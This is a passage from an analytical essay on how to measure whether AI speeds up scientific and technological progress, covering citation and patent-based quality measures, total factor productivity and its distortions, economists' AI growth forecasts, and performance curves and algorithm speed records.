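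Early citations are easier to collect. They work well for ordinary papers. In the data that Ke and colleagues used, citations to nearly 90% of these papers had already peaked and dropped sharply. But this count depends on exceptional papers, for which early citations are most likely to mislead. Citation statistics can also influence policy before other researchers have checked them. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* recounts how the reported fall in disruptiveness reached congressional hearings and White House speeches before *Nature* published a follow-up challenging it.

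Patents may help identify useful discoveries earlier. Van Raan found that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were application-oriented. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) reports that the delay before patents cite such papers had been getting shorter, and examines whether inventors in medicine notice these papers before other scientists do. Patents would not help identify discoveries that nobody can patent.

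Attempts to predict which work will prove important have a mixed record. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) covers the physics and chemistry prizes from 1901 to 2007 and finds that citations predicted winners less well as the fields grew and fragmented. Fame was not a reliable predictor either. The nominees for the 1925 physics prize, which went to James Franck and Gustav Hertz, included Arnold Sommerfeld and Paul Langevin, who had been famous for at least twenty years but never won. Winning the prize also attracts citations, so a test of whether citations predict winners has to use only those from before the award.

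Newer methods assess a paper by its place in the network of citations. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (2025) tests one on papers that led to Nobel Prizes. Success on those papers would show that the method can recognise breakthroughs resembling past winners. It would be weaker evidence that the method works for research by AI, which might draw on earlier papers differently, and no evidence that it works for discoveries that deserved a prize but never got one.

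A fairer comparison would judge every decade at the same age. One would compare the discoveries of the 2030s, as scientists judge them in 2040, with those of the 1990s, as scientists judged them in 2000 rather than today. Both judgments would then miss discoveries whose importance was recognised only later. This method requires opinions recorded at the time, under a standard that later judges can reapply, and it would still mislead if AI changed how quickly scientists recognise good work. Panels could start recording such opinions now and reassess the same discoveries every ten years to learn how inaccurate first judgments tend to be.

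## Counting patents and weighting them by quality

Unlike lists of major discoveries, patent records do not depend on historians deciding decades later what belongs, because an examiner checks each invention against a legal test when the inventor applies. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a skilled practitioner (Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 2005, *Market value and patent citations*). In return for publishing how it works, the inventor gets the right to stop others from using it for a set period. But examiners do not judge how important an invention is, so a raw count gives Alexander Graham Bell's telephone the same weight as an improved cover for a petroleum lamp.

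### What moves the raw count

Changes in the law can raise the number of patents even when there is no more invention. US courts allowed patents on living organisms in 1980 and on business software in 1998. In 1982 a new appeals court made patents easier to enforce, and patenting rose substantially afterwards (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000, *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*). Costs also affect the number, because a company will apply only if it expects the patent to be worth more than the fees and legal work.

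The patent office's budget also affects the count. US grants fell during the 1970s because the office had fewer resources to process applications, which had barely declined. In 1979 it lacked the money to print patents it had already approved. The drop in grants led some observers to fear that invention was declining.

Companies also have strategic reasons to patent. Cohen and colleagues surveyed 1,478 industrial research laboratories in 1994. Besides preventing copying, managers wanted to block rivals from patenting related inventions, have something to bargain with and avoid lawsuits. Chemical companies often used patents to keep rivals from developing substitutes, while semiconductor makers used them to force rivals to negotiate. Even so, most industries relied more on secrecy and reaching the market first than on patents.

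Newer surveys show a similar pattern. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) used US Census data from 2008 to 2015 and found that few companies patent, but those that do account for most of the research. Larger companies protect their ideas much more extensively, and the kind of research they do does not easily explain the difference. A merger could therefore change the number of patents without changing the research.

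Patent counts miss a great deal of progress. Patent law does not cover mathematical theorems or laws of nature, so the theorems that AI proved in 2026 would not appear. Basic science appears only if someone turns it into an invention, and much software never appears. Companies often keep manufacturing methods secret rather than patenting them. Nobody has systematic data on unpatented inventions, so it is hard to tell whether the missing share is growing.

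### Weighting by later citations

A patent cites earlier patents that it builds on, partly to show what its owner cannot claim. The applicant must disclose relevant earlier work, and the examiner decides which citations to include. If companies keep paying for research that builds on an invention, the invention was probably valuable.

Hall and colleagues tested this idea on about 4,800 American manufacturers with the equation

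log *Q* = *a* + log(1 + γ₁ × *R*/*A* + γ₂ × *P*/*R* + γ₃ × *C*/*P*)

*Q* is a company's market value divided by the value of its physical assets, *A*. *R*, *P* and *C* are its accumulated research spending, patents and citations, with older ones counting for less, and *a* varies by year. The three ratios separately measure how much research a company does, how many patents that research yields and how often others cite those patents. Higher values of all three were associated with higher market value. One extra citation per patent added about 3% to market value, and companies averaging 20 or more citations per patent had a market value premium of 54%.

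Market value includes profits that a company gains at its customers' expense, but Hall and colleagues also report a test based on benefits to users. In 1990, Trajtenberg estimated how much hospitals gained from improvements in CT scanners. Those gains were highly correlated with the number of scanner patents weighted by citations, but not with the unweighted number. Individual citations are less reliable. In a survey of inventors, about half of the citations did not correspond to any flow of knowledge.

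Citations also take time to accumulate. The most informative years are roughly the third to the tenth after a patent is granted. To compare newer patents with older ones, Hall and colleagues divide the citations so far by the share that a typical patent has received by that age. If patents usually get a fifth of their citations in the first four years, one with three citations after four years should eventually have 15. But this method gives every patent with no citations yet an estimate of zero, even though some will turn out to matter.

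The result can depend on how citations are included in the total. Suppose a country grants 100 patents in a year. Ten are important and eventually receive 30 citations each, while the other 90 receive one each. Years later, companies file ten times as many patents, perhaps using AI to draft them, but the 900 extra patents receive only 20 citations in total.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
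| Raw count | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total citations | 390 | 410 |
| Patents with at least 20 citations | 10 | 10 |
| Count weighted by citations relative to the year's average | 200 | 2,000 |
| Most-cited tenth of the year's patents | 10 | 100 |

The raw count rises tenfold and total citations rise by 5%. The fourth row uses a formula from Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, who give each patent a weight of

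1 + *C* / *C̄*

where *C* is its citations and *C̄* is the average for patents granted in the same year. This works for comparing companies within a year, which is how Kogan and colleagues use it. Added up over all of a year's patents, however, the weights always come to exactly twice the raw count, because the average patent has a weight of two. Anyone comparing an AI decade with earlier ones needs a standard that does not reset each year.

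### Weighting by the share price

Investors judge a patent long before the citations arrive. The US patent office issues patents on Tuesdays, and Kogan and colleagues measure how far the owner's share price moves, relative to the market, from that Tuesday to Thursday. Their estimate of a patent's value is

ξ = *v* × *M* / (*N* × (1 − π))

*M* is the company's market value on the day before the patents are granted, *v* is the part of the price change that they attribute to patents, and *N* is the number of patents the company receives that day. π is the probability that investors already gave an application of succeeding, which they put at 56%. If *v* is 0.3% for a company worth $10 billion that receives two patents, each patent is worth about $34 million.

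The method can identify patents whose citation counts are misleading. In 2001 IBM patented a system for reserving a place in an aircraft's toilet queue. The patent received 21 citations, which put it in the top fifth of that year's patents. But IBM's share price slipped slightly when the patent was issued, and the company later stopped paying to keep it in force. Amazon's share price rose 34% when its patent on recommending products from the contents of a shopping cart was issued the same year.

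For most patents the signal is much fainter. Kogan and colleagues estimate that patents account for only about 1.5% of the variance in share prices on these days, and they assume that no patent has a negative value. For a company whose shares typically move by 4% over three days, their formula gives a *v* of 0.38% if the price stays flat, 0.41% if it rises by 4% and 0.36% if it falls by 4%. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the company's size and volatility. It is strongly linked with citations across all patents, but the link is more than forty times weaker among patents that one company received in the same year and technology. Kogan and colleagues reassigned the grant dates at random 500 times, and the results suggest that even this weak link is real.

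The sum of these values for each year forms an index that peaks in the 1920s, 1960s and 1990s. A rise of one standard deviation in the index is associated with TFP that is 0.6% to 3.5% higher after five years. That makes the index more useful for whole periods than for single patents, but it has three weaknesses as a measure of an AI decade. It covers only companies listed on the stock market. Some of the value is business taken from competitors, whose growth slows when others in their industry innovate. And because *M* is in the formula, a doubling of share prices in a boom would double the value of the same inventions.

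Filing more patents can also raise the total. Ten patents issued to a company on the same Tuesday share a single estimate, but if they were issued on ten different Tuesdays, their estimated total would be nearly ten times as large, because *v* is always positive.

### Comparing the words in patents

Citations are a poor measure of the quality of 19th-century patents, because the US patent office has recorded them consistently only since 1947. Bell's 1876 telephone patent got its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by 2018, while a 2002 patent for a "method of swinging on a swing" had 11. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by comparing the text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010.

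One way to weight patents by quality is to look for those that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Elias Howe's 1846 sewing-machine patent had no close matches among patents filed in the previous five years but sixteen among those filed in the next five, all for improvements to sewing machines. A lamp-cover patent had seven close matches before it and five after.

To measure similarity, Kelly and colleagues give each word or phrase in a patent the weight

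(its share of the patent's words) × log(*P* / (1 + *P_w*))

where *P* is the number of earlier patents and *P_w* is how many of them contain it. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use "alternating current". If three of some 380,000 earlier patents contained the phrase, its logarithm would be 11.5, compared with 0.7 for a word found in half of them. By 1990, when General Motors patented an alternating-current ignition system, tens of thousands of patents contained the phrase and it would have counted for much less. Kelly and colleagues therefore use the weights from the date of the earlier patent in each pair. They scale each patent's list of weights to a length of one, multiply the matching entries and add the results. The similarity is 0 if two patents share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

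A patent's importance is then

*q* = *FS* / *BS*

*FS* is the sum of a patent's similarity to every patent filed in the next ten years, and *BS* is the same sum for the previous five. Suppose that Tesla's patent and General Motors' both have an *FS* of 60. If *BS* is 10 for Tesla's and 40 for General Motors', dividing *FS* by *BS* gives scores of 6 and 1.5. Tesla's patent scores higher because it was more novel, with less similarity to earlier patents.

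Kelly and colleagues checked the scores against about 250 historically significant patents. On average, the scores ranked these above 74% of all patents, while citation counts ranked them above 54%. Much of that advantage comes from poor early citation records. Adjusting for differences between years changes the figures to 78% and 75%. The method also makes serious mistakes, such as ranking Morse code and pasteurization in the bottom fifth.

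### Waves of breakthroughs since 1840

For their long-run index, Kelly and colleagues adjust each patent's score by subtracting the average score of patents from the same year. They call the top tenth of patents over the whole period breakthroughs, and divide the number of breakthroughs in each year by the US population. They find three waves of breakthroughs.

| Wave | Main technologies |
|---|---|
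| 1870–1880 | Telephones, electric lighting, railways |
| 1920–1935 | Plastics and other chemicals |
| 1985 to the end of the data in 2010 | Computing, genetics, telecommunications |

The waves' dates are approximate. SIEPR's *Which revolution is more historic*, a summary from Stanford's economic policy institute, puts Tesla's motor and the Wright brothers' 1906 aeroplane patent in the late-19th-century wave. The share-price index matches the patent waves in the 1920s and 1990s, but its 1960s peak has no counterpart among them.

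As in Huebner's count, dividing by population hides growth in the total, since the United States had about six times as many people in 2010 as in 1880. The standard for a breakthrough is also far lower than Amodei's for major discoveries. Counting a tenth of nine million patents as breakthroughs gives about 900,000, or more than 5,000 a year.

A rise of one standard deviation in the index goes with productivity growth that is 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year higher over the next ten years. This is a correlation, and something else may drive both. Even at the top of that range, a compressed century, with productivity growth rising from 1.25% to 13% a year, would take a rise in the index of about six standard deviations, assuming that the relationship held so far outside past experience.

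A patent filed in 2036 could not be scored until about 2048, because its score would depend on patents filed up to 2046, which the patent office takes about two years to grant. Kelly and colleagues also tried windows of one and five years, and found that these early scores predicted later citations. Early scores could therefore serve as provisional results, as long as earlier decades were scored with the same short window.

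A surge in patenting can also distort the scores. *FS* and *BS* are sums, so if the number of patents stays constant, a typical patent scores 2, because *FS* covers ten years of later patents and *BS* covers five years of earlier ones. If patenting jumps tenfold just after the patent is filed, it scores 20. Subtracting the year's average returns the typical patent's score to zero, but the gaps between patents also grow tenfold, so more of them exceed a fixed threshold. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with software, where a growing tendency to patent makes earlier software patents look influential. Some of the wave since 1985 could come from this, because US patenting per person rose steeply after 1980.

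### Whether patents have become less original

Park, Leahey and Funk reported that their disruption index fell for patents as well as scientific papers. This decline could be consistent with the wave since 1985 in the index of Kelly and colleagues, who remove each year's average score and so would not detect a general loss of originality. The typical patent could have become less original while the number of exceptional ones grew.

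The decline in disruption may also be partly an artefact. Hall and colleagues note that the average patent now cites more earlier patents than it used to, which would lower the disruption index, as Petersen and colleagues found for papers. The evidence on originality is therefore unsettled even for the decades before 2010, and the text-based index ends before modern AI could have affected it.

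## Using productivity growth as the measure

Productivity statistics measure how much an economy produces from its workers and equipment, whereas patents also record inventions that nobody uses. One such statistic is total factor productivity (TFP), which MacAskill and Moorhouse use in their model.

### Calculating the residual

Nobody observes TFP directly. Statisticians take the growth in output, subtract the growth that extra capital and labour would explain, and call whatever remains TFP growth:

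*g_A* = *g_Y* − *s_K* × *g_K* − *s_L* × *g_L*

Here *g_Y*, *g_K* and *g_L* are the growth rates of output, capital and labour. The weights *s_K* and *s_L* are the shares of total costs that go to capital and labour, and they add up to one.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) has the figures for private businesses outside farming in 2025. Output grew by 2.6%, capital by 2.7% and labour by 1.1%. Weights of 37.5% for capital and 62.5% for labour reproduce the bureau's figure for the growth of the two inputs combined:

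0.375 × 2.7% + 0.625 × 1.1% = 1.7%

Subtracting this from 2.6% leaves 0.9%. The bureau publishes 0.8% because it works with unrounded numbers. Labour productivity (output per hour worked) rose by 2.2% in the same year. It usually grows faster than TFP because it also includes gains from more equipment per worker and a more skilled workforce.

| Period | US TFP growth per year | Yearly growth needed to fit a century at this pace into ten years |
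|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 10.5% |

The 13% target, which comes from a baseline of 1.25% a year, is therefore demanding by recent American standards. That rate looks more typical over a longer period. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) puts US TFP growth at about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and about 0.6% a year from 1970 to 1994.

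Other rich countries make worse baselines. After the Second World War, TFP grew faster in Japan, West Germany and France than in the United States, largely because their companies were adopting methods that already existed. Italy's TFP has barely grown since the late 1990s, although Italian companies have access to the same science as everyone else. A country's TFP depends on how well its companies use the world's knowledge, as well as on how fast that knowledge grows.

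### What TFP has in its favour

TFP weights each discovery by the affected industry's share of spending, so nobody has to decide how much a new alloy is worth relative to a vaccine. If a discovery cuts costs by 10% in an industry that accounts for 5% of spending, economy-wide productivity rises by about 0.5%. The same percentage saving in an industry a hundredth the size adds 0.005%. The figures cover every market sector and go back more than a century, and researchers can't raise them by writing more papers.

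But these weights measure economic value, not scientific importance. MacAskill and Moorhouse include Gödel's incompleteness theorems among the advances of the past century, yet no economist could detect their effect in productivity data. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research, but finds that AI has had only a small effect on total US productivity.

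The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts past research and development as a form of capital, so it subtracts their contribution to output when calculating TFP growth. In 2024, research and development added 0.7 percentage points to capital growth. Capital had a weight of 37.5%, so this lowered TFP growth by about a quarter of a percentage point. TFP then mainly reflects the benefits of research that spread beyond the company that paid for it. If AI led companies to spend much more on research, this treatment would make progress look slower than it was.

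### What else moves the residual

Anything that raises output without adding measured capital or labour ends up in TFP. A factory that adds a night shift, for example, gets more from the same machines. The San Francisco Fed's quarterly series, *Total Factor Productivity*, adjusts for how hard businesses work their staff and equipment. TFP grew by 1.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but after the adjustment it fell by 0.4%. Within those four quarters, the adjusted figure swung from an annual rate of +2.35% to −2.19%, though technical knowledge does not shrink like that. A compression claim looks too good in a boom and too bad in a slump, but these errors should mostly cancel out over ten years.

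A change in the mix of jobs can also raise average productivity. Suppose 80 workers each produce $100 an hour and 20 produce $50, an average of $90. If half of the second group leave, the average rises to $94, although no one has learned to produce more. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* describes this effect in the United States, where tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction. This affects TFP less than labour productivity, because the bureau gives less weight to the hours of lower-paid groups. But the bureau groups workers only by age, education and sex, so part of the effect remains and makes the claim look stronger than it is.

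Hours worked are hard to count. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left its output estimates unchanged. This helped raise estimated labour productivity growth for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* warns of a further bias if the data leave out unauthorized immigrants who are still working, because the missing hours would make productivity look too high.

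Better management can also raise measured productivity without any new technology. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert and colleagues, describes an experiment that gave Indian textile mills free advice on standard practices such as tracking stock and maintaining machines. Productivity rose by 17% within a year, which would count as nearly 13 years of progress at a growth rate of 1.25% a year. If AI helped ordinary companies copy the best-run ones, TFP could rise for a long time, and this would count in favour of the compression claim even if there were no new science.

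### Gains that the price index hides

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so they understate growth whenever they overstate inflation. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus tested this on lighting by calculating what people paid for a fixed amount of light from candles, gas lamps and electric bulbs. Standard price indexes tracked the cost of lamps and fuel but largely didn't account for how much more light they gave. Nordhaus found that between 1800 and 1992 these indexes overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of around a thousand, or about 3.6% a year.

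RAND notes two similar problems today: new products can do things that older ones could not, and many digital services, including chatbots, are free to users. Both lead statisticians to underestimate growth, but they underestimate it in the baseline period too. If they miss a third of true growth both before and after AI, the number of year-equivalents is still correct. The measure understates AI's contribution only if AI increases the share they miss, for instance by producing mostly free services or entirely new goods.

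Economists have argued over whether the unmeasured share of growth is rising, because some blamed mismeasurement for the slow productivity growth after 2004. Chad Syverson replied in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) that the slowdown had cost the United States at least $2.7 trillion of output a year by 2015, far more than any estimate of the unmeasured value of the internet. Growth had also slowed in dozens of countries, whether or not they used much information technology. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found in 2016 that computer hardware had also been mismeasured before the slowdown. Correcting for this made the estimated slowdown larger, because it added more growth to the earlier years than to the later ones.

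This reply is even stronger against the claim that a compressed century took place but doesn't appear in the statistics. A century of growth at the baseline rate multiplies productivity by 3.46, while an ordinary decade multiplies it by 1.13. If the official figures showed only an ordinary decade's growth, statisticians would have to be missing two thirds of the economy's output.

Limited demand could hide progress more easily. Suppose a sector accounts for 10% of spending and its productivity grows by 26% a year, enough to increase tenfold in a decade, while productivity in the rest of the economy grows by 1% a year. At first, overall productivity grows by 3.5% a year. If the sector's prices fall in line with its costs and people buy no more than before, its share of spending drops to about 1% by the end of the decade, and overall growth falls to 1.3%, even though the sector is improving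 as fast as ever. TFP correctly reflects the low value of further improvement to buyers, but it understates the technical progress.

### Investment before the payoff

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson proposed another reason why good technology can coincide with poor productivity figures. They call it the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a technology such as electricity or computing, companies have to retrain workers and reorganise their operations. This is investment, but accountants rarely record it as such.

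Suppose a company takes 10 of its 100 workers off production to redesign how it works. Its measured output falls by 10% while its hours stay the same, so productivity appears to fall. The new way of working is a valuable asset, but the accounts don't count it as capital. When it later helps the company produce more, the extra output is therefore recorded as TFP growth. Measured growth is too low at first and too high afterwards. Syverson writes in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026) that the first phase has lasted well over a decade for some technologies, with a cumulative error of more than 10%. A ten-year test of a compression claim could fall entirely within that first phase.

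People could also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result, but the size of past errors limits how much it can explain. If productivity were 15% above its measured level, the unmeasured part would equal about 11 years of baseline growth. That could hide a doubling of the growth rate over a decade, but not a tenfold increase.

### Forecasts set beside 13% a year

The best-known low forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.55% in total over ten years, as quoted by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) in a book chapter also called *AI in Science*. Acemoglu multiplies the share of work that AI will profitably take over or assist, a little under 5%, by the average cost saving, about 14%. He then reduces the result to account for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

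Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel answered in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) by putting other published estimates into the same formula. Their results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points of extra TFP growth a year, with a median of 0.68. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that the US Congressional Budget Office expects about 0.1 points a year, and that researchers at Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that current models could add 1.1. Anthropic has since cut its corresponding estimate for labour productivity growth from 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2.

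The table adds each forecast to baseline growth of 1.25% a year.

| Forecast | Extra TFP growth per year, in percentage points | Years of baseline progress in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, upper bound | 0.055 | 10.4 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 | 10.8 |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | 0.68 | 15.4 |
| Anthropic researchers, 2025 | 1.1 | 18.7 |
| A century in a decade | 12 | 100 |

Even the estimate by Anthropic's own researchers is less than a tenth of the growth that a compressed century would need. But neither this estimate nor Acemoglu's forecast counts against the claim as much as the table suggests. Acemoglu deliberately leaves out AI's effect on the process of science because he considers large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years, which is the point in dispute. Anthropic's estimate covers what current models can do, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade starts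 only when AI matches the human research effort.

The economist Charles Jones considers AI that makes discoveries, and has used growth of 10% a year as a thought experiment. If all of that growth were TFP, a decade of it would bring 77 years of baseline progress. Jones's newer work is more cautious, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, because it assumes that the slowest tasks limit total output. Cognitive labour accounts for about a third of GDP. If automation made it free and everything else cost as much as before, the same resources would produce 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5, times as much. That 50% gain equals about 33 years of baseline growth. The calculation assumes that the other two thirds stay as they are, whereas believers in a compressed century expect AI to invent better machines and materials too.

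Agrawal and colleagues would call a rise in long-run growth from 2% to 4% transformational. But even if AI caused such a rise, ten years would bring only about as much growth as 20 years at the old rate.

EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against. The bet measures the rise from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. Even so, a single year of 15% growth would be a much smaller achievement than ten years at 13%.

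### Readings from 2026

American labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Syverson. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but the rise over the whole year was 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

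TFP has improved much less than labour productivity. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, puts TFP growth at 0.7% a year since 2023, compared with 0.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 2% in the boom of 1996 to 2004. Much of the recent strength in labour productivity came from adding equipment and using workers and machines more intensively.

It is also unclear whether AI caused the improvement. Carollo and colleagues think it mostly reflects things that happened before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes it to companies shedding staff they had kept on during the pandemic. Growth in hours worked slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers, while none of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries improved. That analysis stops in 2024, before the latest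 models. Syverson, using data up to 2025, finds that industries with more AI did improve more, but the link is weak enough that it could be chance. The link more than doubles in strength if retail, where productivity rose sharply with little AI, is left out, but there is no good reason to exclude it.

Jason Furman, a former White House economist, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom. Both figures measure extra spending, not better technology. Furman believes that AI has also started to raise productivity slightly, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large". Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, places the productivity gains "in the future" in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider,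 2026).

Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reports his view that the economy is moving into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. A statistical model in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) gives a 57% probability that the United States is in a period of high growth using labour productivity, but only 21% using TFP. With data ending in 1997, the model also gave an uncertain result about a boom that is now obvious. The current figures could therefore be the start of a similar boom, with TFP growth of about 2% a year.

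Brynjolfsson also has a bet with Robert Gordon that US labour productivity will grow by more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029, according to geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Productivity grew by 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, so Brynjolfsson is ahead. A win would settle an argument about whether growth has recovered, but growth just above 1.8% would be little evidence of a compressed century.

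### What a high or low reading would prove

If TFP grew by 13% a year for ten years, none of the usual distortions could explain it. Companies can't work their machines three and a half times as hard, and Syverson notes that no whole economy has ever had even a 5-to-10-point rise in productivity growth. Such a decade would confirm the version of the claim that MacAskill and Moorhouse model, but it wouldn't show that science had caused the growth. AI that did the work of accountants and drivers at a fraction of the cost would raise TFP while adding nothing to biology or physics. Crediting science would require tracing the gains to particular discoveries, and Amodei's prediction about biology would need separate evidence.

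If TFP kept growing at the old 1.25% for a decade after AI matched human research effort, that would count heavily against MacAskill and Moorhouse's model. It would be only weak evidence against Amodei's argument, because a hundred major discoveries in biology might barely affect TFP while most of the resulting treatments were still in trials.

Productivity growth of 3% a year would be the hardest result to interpret. Ten years of it would equal 24 years of progress at the baseline rate, but no one could tell from the figures alone how much came from new knowledge and how much from wider use of existing knowledge. Growth would also be faster than in the boom of 1996 to 2004, and many people would take it as proof that AI had transformed science.

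## Tracking single fields against fixed yardsticks

A rise in national productivity doesn't show which fields of science sped up. To measure progress in a single field, researchers can choose a quantity that specialists already record, such as the price of solar panels or the number of famous problems still open, before the results come in. But few fields have such a quantity, and those that do tend to have results that are easy to check, whereas biologists, chemists and physicists mostly rely on one another's judgement.

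### Performance curves

A performance curve is a record over time of what a technology can do, or of its cost per unit of performance. Moore's law, the best-known example, originally said that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) generalises it to any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law relates cost to experience instead:

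cost = *a* × *X*^(−*b*)

Here *X* is the number of units made so far, and *a* is the cost of the first. If *b* is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% each time *X* doubles. Theodore Wright introduced the idea in 1936 in a study of aircraft costs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at better ways of making a fixed design, and so left out improvements from new designs.

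The two laws agree as long as production grows at a steady rate. If *X* grows by 36% a year, Wright's formula has the cost falling by about 9% a year, just as a version of Moore's law would. If an AI boom then raised the growth of *X* to 85% a year, the cost would fall by about 18% a year, even though manufacturers were learning no more from each doubling than before. Anyone who finds cost falling faster over time should therefore also plot it against cumulative production, to see whether faster growth in production explains the change.

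In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested both laws on dozens of technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law "not far behind". *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Moore's law, the simpler curve over time, is therefore good enough for most purposes, though an AI-driven production boom would make the two forecasts diverge.

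### Detecting a change of slope

A technology's price changes unevenly from year to year, so a few steep falls do not prove that progress has sped up. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large ordinary forecast errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. They tested the model on 53 technologies by forecasting from past dates and comparing the forecasts with actual costs. After scaling, the errors for many different technologies followed the same distribution.

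The errors have two causes. Future shocks accumulate, and the old slope is itself only an estimate. If the shocks in different years are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

σ² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate. Farmer and Lafond also allow for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, which makes the error band wider if good years tend to follow good years.

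Suppose a solar panel costs $1 per watt today and the logarithm of its price has fallen by 0.10 a year (about 10%) for 30 years, with σ equal to 0.15. The forecast for ten years from now is 37 cents. The standard deviation of the error in the logarithm is √(0.0225 × 13.3), or 0.55, so the 95% band runs from 13 cents to $1.08. Dividing the actual fall in the logarithm by 0.10 gives the year-equivalents.

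| Price after ten years | Years of baseline progress | Position relative to the 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 37 cents | 10 | At the centre |
| 14 cents | 20 | Just inside |
| 5 cents | 30 | Outside |
| 0.005 cents | 100 | Far outside |

A doubling of the pace would not clearly stand out until about the twelfth year. A tenfold speed-up would show in the first year, when the price would drop to 37 cents, below the expected range of 67 cents to $1.22. Converting a price into years of progress is less certain than detecting a speed-up. A price of 5 cents represents 30 years of progress if the true slope was 0.10, but the 30 years of data also fit slopes from 0.05 to 0.15, so it could represent anywhere from about 20 to 65 years.

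A hundred years of progress may also be more than a technology can physically deliver. In the example, the price would have to fall by a factor of 22,000, which the cost of glass and metal alone would probably prevent. The amount of progress required also varies widely between technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts 97% of US patents into technologies and estimates how fast each technology improves from how central its patents are in the patent network. The slowest, a group of mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles, improves by 1.9% a year, and the fastest, software for managing networks, by 228.8%. At those rates, a century would multiply the performance of the hair and wrinkle devices by 6.6 and that of the software by a 52-digit number. A test could reasonably require a century of progress in a decade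 from the devices, but it would have to use a much shorter span than a century for the software.

These rates are estimates from patents. Measured curves are scarcer. The Santa Fe Performance Curve Database covers 66 technologies and ends in 2013, so it is a useful baseline from before modern AI, but someone would have to extend each series to look for a change.

### Seven records in algorithms

Algorithms are a good place to look for an early effect of AI, because improving one doesn't require a factory or a clinical trial. Programmers and mathematicians keep several long-running records of these improvements. The natural date to check for a break in the trend is January 2026, near when the number of new papers jumped.

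| Record | What people measure | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a set standard | About 700 times faster from 2019 to 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip | An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the 2.59-second record by 23% |
| Hutter Prize | Compressed size of a fixed portion of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
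| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimisation program | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the releases of 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Better solutions to a public set of optimisation problems | Biggest waves in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Matrix multiplication | Best proven bound on how the work grows with the size of the matrices | Exponent down from 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 |

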